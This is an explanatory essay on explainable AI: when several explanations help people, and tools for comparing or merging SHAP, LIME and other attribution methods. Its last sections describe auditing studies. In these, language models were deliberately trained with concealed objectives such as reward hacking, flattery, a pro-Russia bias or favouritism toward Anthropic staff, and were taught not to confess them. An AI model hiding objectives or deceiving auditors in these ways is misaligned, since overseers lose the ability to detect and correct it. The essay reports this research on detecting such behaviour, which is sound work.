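Some of the texts also contained reasons to trust the model that were not in the chart. For example, the text next to a heat map of a circuit board mentioned that such maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Reading this could increase someone's trust in the model even if they had learned nothing from the heat map.

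The researchers calculated that almost all the gain in trust was statistically linked to the gain in perceived understanding. They acknowledge that people may have trusted the predictions more because they understood the charts, or because a fluent text gave them an unfounded sense of understanding. Asking participants to predict each model's output for a few new cases would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

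The loan experiment is a reason to take the worrying possibility seriously, because its language-model chat produced the most over-reliance. GPT-4 is much weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model that writes better could just as easily make a mistaken account more persuasive.

### When a second explanation helped

The clearest evidence that several explanations help comes from showing people more than one counterfactual. In a 2023 laboratory study about a loan application, Bove, Lesot and colleagues tested 112 non-experts (*Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*). People who saw several counterfactuals did better on a test of understanding and were more satisfied than people who saw one.

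A single counterfactual can look like the only way to change a decision. The analyst in the previous section mistook one counterfactual, an income of £45,000, for a minimum income. A second counterfactual that removed the missed payments would have exposed the mistake. Both have the same format and address the same question, so the reader can compare them directly.

Two kinds of explanation helped people in a study of misinformation, but only when the explanations agreed. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, asked 213 people to each judge whether eight claims about COVID-19 were true. GPT-4o had written a "content" explanation about each claim's wording and a "social" explanation about who had made the claim and where. Participants never saw an overall verdict from the AI.

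| Explanations shown | Correct judgments | Rated usefulness (1–7) | Rated understanding of the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | not asked | not asked |
| Content only | 73% | 4.39 | 4.00 |
| Social only | 71% | 4.55 | 3.70 |
| Both, in agreement | 85% | 5.74 | 4.66 |
| Both, in conflict | 61% | 4.84 | 3.67 |

People did better on the test with two agreeing explanations than with one, but two conflicting explanations helped no more than none. Yet people rated the conflicting pair as more useful than either explanation alone, another case where ratings didn't match test results.

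In a second experiment with 231 people, the researchers showed the explanations one after the other and included political claims. Accuracy was 69% to 78% when the explanations agreed and 22% to 35% when they conflicted. When two explanations conflict about a true-or-false claim, one of them is always right, so people with scores this low usually sided with the wrong one.

Participants described several ways of handling conflicting explanations. Some kept to their first impression and used whichever explanation supported it. Others compared the arguments, and one moved away from a well-organised explanation after noticing gaps in its reasoning. Some gave more weight to the speaker's record, while others thought the wording of the claim was better evidence. A few couldn't decide, including one who was "very back and forth on this one". Gong and colleagues suspected that conflicting explanations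 strengthened people's existing beliefs, but in the first experiment they found no strong evidence that these did so more than other explanations.

Here too, agreement between explanations did not mean that the model was right. In the larger pool of claims from which the researchers chose, GPT-4o's final verdict was right for only 44% of claims with agreeing explanations, compared with 87% of those with conflicting ones. With a different selection of claims, agreement might therefore have misled people instead of helping them. Because the experiment tested whether people could judge claims, it is only indirect evidence about how well they understand a model's decision logic.

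Conflict can be useful when people would otherwise trust a model too much. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, gave 178 people 20 hotel reviews and asked which were real and which were fake. A model offered a prediction for each review and was wrong about eight of them. The researchers divided participants into four groups:

- One group saw only the prediction.
- Another also saw highlighted words that supported it.
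- A third saw those words along with the opposite prediction from a second model, and the words that supported that.
- The last group saw the words for and against the prediction, all from the first model.

People who saw the second model's case followed wrong predictions significantly less often than people who saw only the supporting words. They also followed them less often than people who saw both sides from one model. That last group also had extra material to read, so the amount of reading alone doesn't explain the benefit.

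However, the dissent didn't make people significantly more accurate. Someone who rejects two more wrong predictions but gets the same total score must also have rejected two more correct ones. The result therefore suggests less deference to the predictions rather than better judgment. That may still be useful where wrongly accepting a prediction does more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

Reingold and colleagues also chose only reviews on which the two models disagreed, which made up only 10% of the test data. In ordinary use, people would see disagreement much less often and might react to it differently. No group saw the second model's prediction without its highlighted words, so the prediction alone may have been enough to make people more cautious.

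The second opinion in this study came from another model, so the result may not apply to an analyst who sees LIME and SHAP disagree about a single model.

### What could explain the mixed results?

More explanations take longer to read and are harder to remember. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, students had to put the explanations away before making predictions, and some found it difficult to remember what they had learned. The composite lowered their accuracy by 2.1 points in that test and raised it by 7.4 points in the counterfactual test, where the explanations stayed in view. Both changes are within the margin of error, but they are what we would expect if four explanations are hard to remember.

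Reading load can't explain everything, though. In the misinformation experiments, the agreeing and conflicting pairs contained similar amounts of text but led to very different results. The content of the explanations mattered as well as their number.

Two explanations can also contain useful information that almost nobody will extract. In the small loan model, the analyst had a SHAP score of −16 for income and a counterfactual with a score of 58. An analyst who knows how SHAP works can combine them to find out what would happen to a low earner with no missed payments, which neither explanation shows alone.

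SHAP averages the effect of income over two orders. If income changes first, the score moves from the background case's 60 to the unknown score $s$ of a low earner with a clean record. If income changes second, the score moves from 58 to the applicant's 30. Therefore

$$-16=\frac{(s-60)+(30-58)}{2}$$

which gives $s=56$. That is above the cut-off of 50, which disproves the minimum-income rule.

This calculation works because the model has only two features. With ten features, each at its current or background value, there are 1,024 combinations, and an analyst can't work out the model's output for all of them from ten SHAP scores and a counterfactual. In the two-feature case, a second counterfactual would have given the analyst the same fact without algebra. Complementary explanations are therefore most likely to help when the reader can see how they fit together, or when a tool combines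 them for the reader.

The task also affects what counts as help. An extra explanation may help a loan officer by prompting a second look at a bad recommendation, even if the officer doesn't learn how the model works. An analyst trying to predict the model's behaviour needs information about cases the explanations don't cover. The bike-rental participants beat the model but missed most of its weak spots, which shows that success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other.

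The evidence on expertise is limited. About 22% of participants in the loan experiment had some background in machine learning. They tended to trust the system more, but they were not noticeably more accurate or better at resisting wrong advice. In the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, less frequent users of explanation tools reported larger gains in understanding and trust. However, 59% of the sample claimed to use such tools at least weekly, which seems very high for people recruited online, so their answers may not measure experience well.

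None of these experiments tested specialists who compare explanation methods as part of their job. Experts' opinions of a tool such as XALIGN don't measure how well they understand a model when using it.

A better experiment would give separate groups no explanations, explanations from one method, explanations from another, or both, and then test everyone on cases that none of the explanations covered. It would also need a group that spent as long reading one method's explanations as the group with both spent reading theirs. Otherwise, a benefit from spending more time could look like a benefit from comparing methods.

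An analyst can use a simpler version of the test without waiting for that research. After reading the SHAP scores, the bank's analyst can write down predictions for 20 applicants the charts don't cover, including some for whom the model makes surprising decisions. The analyst can then read the counterfactuals, predict the outcomes for another 20 similar applicants, and run the model on all 40. Going from 13 correct to 15 could easily be luck, but if the model refused half the applicants and the score stays near 50%, the analyst hasn't learned how the model decides from either explanation.

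## Can tools take over part of the comparison?

Software can do much of the routine work of comparing explanations, such as lining up charts, combining scores and checking that two methods used the same settings. Researchers have tried four approaches, and each leaves the analyst with a decision to make.

| Approach | What it does | What the analyst still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Shows several explanations of one model together | What a mismatch means |
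| Aggregation | Merges several sets of scores into one | Whether the merged score measures anything useful |
| Restriction | Divides up the data, or retrains the model, so that explanations match | Whether the result still answers the original question |
| Procedure | Checks the settings behind each explanation, or scores its quality | Which settings and which score suit the question |

### Seeing the explanations side by side

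XALIGN (October 2026) displays if-then rules next to three attributions of the same model: LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, which calculates exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees. Visagreement (2025) also lets people explore disagreements, but only between local attributions.

The developers tried XALIGN on the German Credit data with a random forest of 200 trees, which classified 76% of 300 test applicants correctly. The screen shows one grid for each attribution method. Each row is a feature, and each cell is a range of its values, such as ages 20 to 25. Red cells mark values that on average raised the predicted risk of bad credit, and blue cells mark values that lowered it. A square inside each cell shows how many of the forest's rules for "bad credit" include those values. The software gets these rules by recording the conditions along every path through every tree.

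The attributions and the rules agreed about savings below 100 Deutschmarks. All three attributions were red, and many rules for bad credit included this condition. For "other installment plans", which records whether the applicant is paying off something elsewhere, the three attributions agreed with one another, but the rules indicated the opposite. The developers advise caution about this feature.

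The mismatch may come from how the tool counts rules. Suppose one tree sorts 100 applicants. It uses a single rule to predict bad credit for all 20 who have other instalment plans. It divides the other 80 into eight groups, each with its own rule, and predicts bad credit for three of these groups, which contain 12 people in total. The tree then has three "bad credit" rules for people without other plans and one for people with them, so the larger square is in the "no other plans" cell. Yet the tree predicts bad credit for 15% of people without other plans and 100% of people with them.

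A rule count therefore mostly reflects how finely the trees divide a group, not the size of an effect. A rule that covers two people counts as much as one that covers 200. The XALIGN paper makes a similar point about its second case, a weather model, where splits deep in the trees added many rules but hardly changed the average prediction. Yet it still treats large squares as support for an attribution, which gives the counts too much weight. An analyst could settle the instalment question by changing only that entry for the 300 test applicants and running the forest again.

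Average colours can mislead too. In the weather model, the lowest height of a cloud event appeared in many rules for all three classes, but its cells were mostly pale. The feature may have little effect, or it may raise the prediction for some events and lower it for others, so that the effects cancel out.

Two visualisation experts and a meteorologist tried the tool on the weather data. All three agreed that they could identify the features driving the predictions and that the tool would help them avoid trusting a model too much. They all strongly agreed that they would use it on other data. But only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The meteorologist found it hard to connect the rules with the attributions. The study had only three participants and no other tool for comparison, so it can't show whether XALIGN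 improves understanding. It does suggest that people can find the important features on such a display without knowing how the model combines them.

### Merging the scores

A merged explanation spares the analyst from reading several charts. The simplest way to make one is to convert each method's scores to ranks and average the ranks. This avoids adding a LIME weight to a SHAP score, but it discards the gaps between scores, so a feature that comes a close second is treated the same as one that comes a distant second.

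Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, gave more weight to methods that match the others. They borrowed an idea from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by looking up similar old ones:

1. Explain many cases with every method.
2. For a new case, find the cases whose explanations by one method, say LIME, are most similar to its own.
3. Check whether SHAP's explanations of those same cases are also similar to its explanation of the new case. If they are, the two methods are well aligned.
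4. Average each method's alignment with all the others, and use the result as its weight when averaging the ranks.

They tested this with five attribution methods and neural networks trained on eight datasets. The weighted merger matched or beat the plain average of ranks on seven of the eight datasets for explanations of single predictions, but it brought no significant improvement for global explanations.

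The test is weak evidence of faithfulness. Pirie and colleagues used the merged scores to weight the features in a second, simpler model, which predicts a case's outcome from the five most similar cases. They then measured that model's accuracy. High accuracy shows that the features are useful for predicting the outcome, but the neural network may have used different ones. The weighting of the methods also favours the majority. If four methods are near-copies of one another, they will raise each other's weights and outweigh the fifth, even when the fifth is right.

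The same problem limits every average. Suppose $K$ methods all estimate the same quantity, each with random error of variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two methods have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{Ks^2+K(K-1)rs^2}{K^2}=s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{K}\right)$$

With six methods and unrelated errors ($r=0$), the variance falls to $0.17s^2$. With $r=0.8$ it falls only to $0.83s^2$, about what 1.2 independent methods would give. Adding more methods hardly helps, because the variance can never fall below $0.8s^2$. Averaging six runs of SHAP with freshly drawn background cases is closer to the $r=0$ case, and it is a good way to steady a ranking that changes from run to run, but it doesn't correct a mistake that every run shares.

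### Does the average measure anything?

The formula assumes that all the methods estimate the same quantity, and often they don't. For the rectangle 3 metres wide and 1 metre high, the gradient was (1, 3) and the Shapley scores from a zero baseline were (1.5, 1.5), which average to (1.25, 2.25). The gradient is in square metres per metre and the Shapley scores are in square metres, so the average is neither a slope nor a share of the area. Rescaling both sets of scores removes the units, but the average still has no meaning.

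Averaging scores can also hide conflict between methods. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) gives the example of three methods that score a feature $v$, $v$ and $-2v$. The mean is zero, which suggests the feature doesn't matter, even though every method gave it a nonzero score. The paper proposes a way of combining scores that penalises conflicting signs but still gives the feature some importance.

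Other researchers have adjusted the average in different ways. *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus* (2023) tested five ways of merging explanations on four artificial datasets and found limitations in all of them. *WISCA* (2025) puts scores on a common scale and gives more weight to explanations of confident predictions. At the lowest confidence, the attribution falls to zero. This may suit an overview of the model, but it plays down borderline cases, which often include a bank's most disputed refusals.

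Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, offer the best reply to the objection that an average measures nothing. They choose the weights so that the merged scores do a specific job as well as possible. One such job is to predict how the output responds when the input changes. A measure called infidelity gives the average squared error of these predictions:

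$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=E_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input $x$, $I^{\top}\phi$ is the drop in output that the scores $\phi$ predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. The merged scores now have a definite meaning, whatever the original methods were designed to measure.

Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose blurring part of an image lowers the output by 12 points, and two explanations predict drops of 4 and 10. Their squared errors are 64 and 4, or 34 on average. The mean prediction is 7, with a squared error of 25. The improvement of 9 equals the average squared distance of the two predictions from their mean. Decker and colleagues prove that this holds for any weights $\omega_i$ that add up to 1 and a whole family of quality measures $Q$, where lower is better:

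$$Q(\phi^{\omega})=\sum_i\omega_iQ(\phi^i)-\text{spread}$$

The merged explanation $\phi^{\omega}$ is never worse than the weighted average quality of its parts, but it can be worse than the best part. In the example, the second explanation alone had an error of 4. Optimised weights avoid this because they can put all the weight on one method.

The experiments with image classifiers fit this pattern. The table shows infidelity for the best of seven methods, the plain average of all seven, and the average with optimised weights.

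| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain average was worse than the best single method on all five networks. A version that lowered the scores of features on which the methods disagreed did about as well as the plain average. The optimised weights always did best, even though the researchers chose them using only 50 random changes per image and tested them on 200 new ones. The changes blurred pixels, but on ResNet18 the advantage also held when the test replaced pixels with zeros or the image's average value.

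The analyst still has to choose which property the weights should be optimised for. Decker and colleagues also optimised weights for stability, so that the explanation would change little when the input changed. On ResNet18, that merger had an infidelity of 2.956, which was worse than that of a plain average of the explanations. They warn that merging will not remove a weakness shared by all the methods.

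An analyst who knows which changes to the input matter may not need to merge explanations. Sarpong and Commey describe an earlier result by Yeh and colleagues that the scores with the lowest infidelity are a least-squares fit to the model's responses. For a simple credit model with six features, an analyst can run the model on a few hundred altered applicant records and calculate those scores directly. A photograph has far too many pixels for that, so combining seven existing heat maps is a useful shortcut.

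*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) describes a way to merge explanations into scores that are simple or insensitive to small changes in the input. Both properties are convenient for a reader, but an explanation can have them and still be wrong about the model.

### Finding regions where methods agree

Instead of averaging conflicting explanations, an analyst can look for parts of the data where they don't conflict. GRANITE, the January 2026 method by Herbinger and colleagues, does this automatically. Their illustration uses the model

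$$f=3x_1x_2+x_3+2x_4$$

where $x_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. An explanation that includes interactions gives $x_1$ an effect of $3x_1x_2$. One that leaves them out gives it zero, because the positive and negative effects cancel. But among cases with $x_2=1$, both explanations give $3x_1$, and among cases with $x_2=-1$, both give $-3x_1$. Dividing the data by $x_2$ removes the disagreement and reveals how the model uses $x_1$.

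The software finds such divisions by growing a decision tree. It tries up to 40 cut-off points for each feature, recalculates both explanations on either side, and keeps the cut that most reduces their disagreement. It then repeats this within each region. It stops at a maximum depth or when a region would contain too few cases, and removes cuts that made little difference.

For a model of hourly bike rentals, splitting the data by working day and hour showed that demand peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. For a boosted-tree model, the disagreement over interactions fell to 30% of its original level after one round of splits, 12% after two and 4% after three. Three rounds can produce up to eight regions, and the analyst has to read a separate explanation for each.

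The method could have prevented the false minimum-income rule in the small loan model. If we group applicants by missed payments, a low income subtracts 4 points for those with none and 28 points for those with two. An analyst who saw both figures would be unlikely to conclude that the bank refuses everyone with a low income.

However, dividing the data also changes what the SHAP scores measure. Everyone in the second group has missed two payments, so a SHAP chart calculated within that group gives missed payments a score of zero. A refused applicant who saw only this chart might think the missed payments didn't matter, so the chart has to include the group's definition.

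GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends, and has more difficulty with smooth interactions. Suppose a set of rectangles has widths and heights spread evenly and independently over some range. Cutting both ranges in half gives four regions and reduces the average gap between the two explanations to a quarter. Using 16 regions reduces it to a sixteenth, but no number of regions removes it. The analyst eventually has to decide that the remaining disagreement is small enough to ignore. Herbinger and colleagues partly avoid the problem by letting pairs of features, such as hour and temperature, keep their joint effect.

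### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Developers can also train the model to make its explanations more similar. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks for both accuracy and similarity between two explanations, the gradient and Integrated Gradients. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how much weight the similarity gets in training.

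On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training hadn't targeted, rose from 56% to 79%. On electricity data, the change reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

The network may have learned to produce explanations that agree with each other but are uninformative. To check this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that couldn't help with predictions. On the electricity data, at least one random feature appeared in LIME's top five for 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement. This rules out explanations that are pure noise, but it can't show whether the useful features are ranked correctly, since a reasonable network will ignore random features anyway.

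The retrained networks also behaved more like linear models, which would make them easier to understand. But that doesn't fully explain the agreement. Using a standard technique called weight decay to make ordinary networks similarly close to linear hardly improved agreement.

Training for agreement may therefore produce a simpler model, but nobody has shown that it helps people understand the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that agreement doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable, and they didn't test whether people made better judgments about the retrained networks. Researchers could test this directly by asking people to predict the outputs of retrained and ordinary networks on new cases.

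Until someone runs it, agreement in a retrained model deserves less trust than agreement in an ordinary one. If the developer rewarded the model for making two methods match, we would expect them to match whether or not they are right. Retraining also can't resolve a conflict about decisions a bank has already made, because those came from the old model.

Replacing the model with another type has the same drawback. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, already shows strong agreement on many datasets, so a bank might switch to it. But the new model may reach the same decisions in a different way. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 pairwise comparisons of models across 24 datasets and concluded that model type was the main reason attributions differed among models with equivalent predictions.

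### Checking whether a disagreement is substantive

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a four-step protocol for investigating a conflict between two attributions:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a slower, more precise run.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks find no difference that could explain the conflict.

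In the German Credit case, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP gave partly conflicting results for age. In the TreeSHAP results, being young raised the predicted risk, and several middle and higher age ranges lowered it. KernelSHAP gave a similar result for the youngest applicants but scores close to zero for most other ages. The XALIGN paper suggests that the effect of age may be weak or sensitive to the choice of method.

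The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the forest's predicted probability of bad credit, with age as a single feature, and then looks up how each program fills in absent features. TreeSHAP has an interventional version and a conditional one. Older people have often been in their jobs longer, so the conditional version could attribute some of the effect of job tenure to age. If TreeSHAP used the conditional version and KernelSHAP used the interventional one, the two programs computed different quantities, and the analyst should rerun them with matching settings.

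If the settings already match, the third step is to give KernelSHAP more samples. Twenty features have more than a million possible combinations, and KernelSHAP tries only some of them, whereas TreeSHAP calculates its result exactly. The analyst can keep increasing the number of samples until the scores stabilize.

In this case the fourth step should never be needed, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP calculate the same Shapley values when they use the same output, value function and background cases. A gap that remained after the first three steps would indicate a bug, not a fact about how the forest uses age.

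The protocol is quick and would catch many false alarms, but it doesn't check the path, which is one of Sarpong and Commey's five mathematical choices. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, which differ in their path, gave correct but different scores for $(x_1+x_2)^3$, and these scores would pass the first three checks. The analyst should therefore add the path to the second step, and shouldn't take "substantive" to mean that one method must be wrong.

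Software could do most of this work. A program that runs both methods already has the output, the baseline and the number of samples for each, so it could warn the analyst when these differ. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers, in a ten-item checklist, to publish this information with every attribution. The analyst would still have to choose the background cases.

### Choosing the explanation with the best score

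Another option is to score each explanation's faithfulness automatically and keep the winner. The difficulty is that the scores conflict as well. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that for any two of three common measures, there are cases where they rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One of the measures is infidelity. The other two test a short list of important features:

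- **Comprehensiveness** is how far the prediction falls when we remove the listed features. A larger fall is better.
- **Sufficiency** is how far it falls when we keep only the listed features. A smaller fall is better.

Suppose a model predicts a 90% risk of default for an applicant with missed payments, a low income and a short credit history. One explanation names missed payments as the main reason, and the other names the short history. The analyst removes features by replacing them with favourable values and gets these predictions:

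| What the model receives | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| All three problems | 90% |
| Everything except missed payments | 45% |
| Everything except the short history | 80% |
| Only missed payments | 10% |
| Only the short history | 40% |

Removing missed payments lowers the predicted risk by 45 points, while removing the short history lowers it by only 10, so missed payments score better on comprehensiveness. The short history scores better on sufficiency, where a smaller drop is better, because keeping only that feature lowers the risk by 50 points, compared with 80 for keeping only missed payments. Missed payments raise the risk a lot in combination with a low income but little on their own. If the bank refuses anyone above 50%, comprehensiveness matters more to the applicant, because a clean payment record would have brought approval. Sufficiency is more useful to someone who wants to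 know which single problem raises the predicted risk most by itself.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts don't show that one measure is faulty. An explanation that lists only "missed payments" could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and each measure tests one of these claims. An analyst can choose a measure by deciding which claim the explanation will be used to make.

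They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Official guidance requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered" but doesn't prescribe a method for choosing them. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values with an approved applicant as the baseline and naming the factors with the largest scores. The small loan model's scores of this kind were −16 for income and −14 for missed payments. A notice with room for one reason would name income, although a clean payment record would also have got the applicant the loan. The law requires the reason to be accurate, which narrows the choice, but it doesn't specify whether the "principal reason" is the factor with the largest share of the gap from the baseline.

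Even a single measure can rank a different method first when the replacement values change, as happened when Han and colleagues switched from zeros to random noise. The deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first to see how fast the prediction falls. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, used it to compare more than 15 attribution methods and found that the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the pixels. They prove that this can happen even with a linear model. Take $f=2x_1+x_2$ at (1, 5). If we replace features with zero, removing $x_2$ changes the output by 5 and removing $x_1$ changes it by 2, so gradient times input is right to rank $x_2$ first. If we add the same amount of noise to either feature, $x_1$ changes the output twice as much, so the plain gradient is right to rank $x_1$ first.

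The reverse test, called insertion, starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. It ranked the methods more consistently, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score came from images unlike the network's training images. A consistent ranking can therefore reflect how the network handles such images.

Taking a vote among several measures again raises the problem of correlated errors. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that measures that work in similar ways tend to rank explanation methods similarly, so three deletion-style tests may count as little more than one vote. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different kinds of measure and reporting where they conflict. This is more honest than quoting one score, but the analyst then has to deal with disagreement among the measures as well as among the explanation methods.

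*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids some of these difficulties by testing explanation methods on models whose behaviour is known in advance. It notes that most measures compare methods only roughly on ordinary models, because nobody knows the correct attributions. The bank's analyst could use the small loan model as such a test. That model applies a 24-point penalty to applicants with both a low income and missed payments, so a tool meant to find combined effects should report that penalty. SHAP's −16 and −14 would fail the test, even though they are correct Shapley values. Software can run hundreds of these tests overnight, but a person has to decide which kinds of behaviour the real model might have and which of them matter to the bank.

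## What changes when the model under study is a large language model?

The bank's analyst could settle many conflicts between explanations by changing one entry in an application and rerunning the credit model. The same test works on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text and answers in text. But a prompt has no fixed list of features to change, and the behaviour of interest may appear in only a few kinds of conversation.

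Besides the model's ordinary answers, the analyst can now compare several views of how it works:

- **Written reasoning** is the text that many models produce before their final answer. It may leave out whatever actually drove the answer.
- **Self-explanations** are the model's answers when someone asks why it did something.
- **Probes** are small classifiers that look for one concept, such as the user's gender, in the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing text.
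- **Feature dictionaries** break the activations down into thousands of recurring patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers call these patterns features too, although they lie inside the model. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, and another language model usually writes a label for each one.
- **Circuits** are proposed sub-networks that carry out a particular task.

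A large language model's written reasoning and its self-explanation can share mistakes because the same model writes both. If it has learned to give respectable reasons for its answers, it can give the same wrong reason in both.

### How many explanations can one small network have?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests for circuits rule out all but one explanation. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible circuit. They also fixed the purpose and form of the explanation in advance, requiring each one to specify which logic gates the network used to compute XOR and where those gates were.

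They searched in two directions:

1. Starting from circuits, they cut out every possible sub-network and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. There were 85. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activity of each unit and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.
2. Starting from algorithms, they wrote down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for places in the network where each would fit. To test a fit, they swapped internal values between inputs and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 fits that passed perfectly, with some for each algorithm.

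An even smaller network shows how incompatible accounts can pass. Its inputs are $a$ and $b$, its two hidden units are $u=a+b$ and $v=\max(0,\,a+b-0.5)$, and its output is $3u-4v$.

| Inputs that are on | $u$ | $v$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each unit has a low, a middle and a high value. The unit detects "at least one input is on" if the analyst draws a line between low and middle, and "both inputs are on" if the line is between middle and high. XOR means at least one but not both, so the analyst can give the first role to $u$ and the second to $v$, or the other way round. Both accounts fit every row of the table.

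We can decide between the two accounts with a swap. Suppose one input is on, but we give $u$ the value 2, which it normally has when both are on. The output becomes $3\times2-4\times0.5=4$, which counts as 1 if we treat anything above 0.5 as 1. The first account predicts 1, because $u$ signals "at least one" and $v$ doesn't signal "both". The second account predicts 0, so it is wrong. In the network that Méloux and colleagues studied, many accounts remained possible even after swaps, partly because a network often has more units than it needs, so several sub-networks can do the same job.

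In small networks trained on logic gates, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that a language model, with far more to learn, might have fewer competing explanations. But nobody has shown that the competing explanations disappear at that scale.

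### Can conflicting explanations all be legitimate?

One reply is that a network doesn't need to have a single correct explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real mechanism. The best way to divide up a network may likewise depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs or detect deception. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes a stricter view, reserving "mechanistic" for falsifiable accounts of real causes in the network and excluding rules of thumb that only help with prediction.

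The reply works for explanations that can all be true together, such as "this part of the network computes XOR" and "this unit detects that both inputs are on", which describe different levels. It doesn't work for the two accounts of $u$ and $v$, which describe the same units at the same level and predict different results for the swap. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control the outputs may not need a unique explanation. That is reasonable as long as the person stays within the cases already tested, but someone who plans to edit the network needs to know which account is right.

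In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) looked for the same kind of conflict in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model's task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other by naming the recipient. Mahale ran circuit-finding software under 15,840 combinations of settings, all with precedents in published work, and turned each result into a short statement about the circuit's size and location. About half the combinations found a circuit. Two statements picked at random differed 73% of the time. The most common statement described a large circuit in the early layers, and the next most common described a small circuit in the late layers.

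Some of that disagreement may be harmless, because a small circuit can be concentrated in a different place from a large one without contradicting it. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and counted only their location, the disagreement fell to 27%. It was 38% for random circuits, so the software had found something about the model. But two analysts could still run the same software with defensible settings and point to different parts of the network. The study covers one old model and one task, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

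### Finding a behaviour that someone planted

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and other investigators try to find out what it is, so their findings can be checked against a known answer. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes such a game with four human teams. The model had learned to conceal an objective involving reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. Three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to show which tools matter, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer.

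*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) replaced the human teams with a software agent that could repeat the audit thousands of times. The benchmark contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, or scepticism about AI regulation. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All were then trained, some more strongly than others, not to confess it.

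The agent, a relatively small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model under study in every run. In most runs it also had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text instead of answering a user | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
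| Prefilling: the agent chooses the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model to write varied prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods, which don't look inside the model. Their success depended on the helper model, since the same techniques made no difference when the agent had to write every prompt itself.

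Internal tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For these, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with an internal tool. One such model was sceptical about AI regulation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a feature dictionary. The dictionary's features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. With an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs. With the stronger training against confession, internal tools lowered the average success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

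No internal tool helped the agent find another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism.

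### Did the agent fail to use the tools or misread them?

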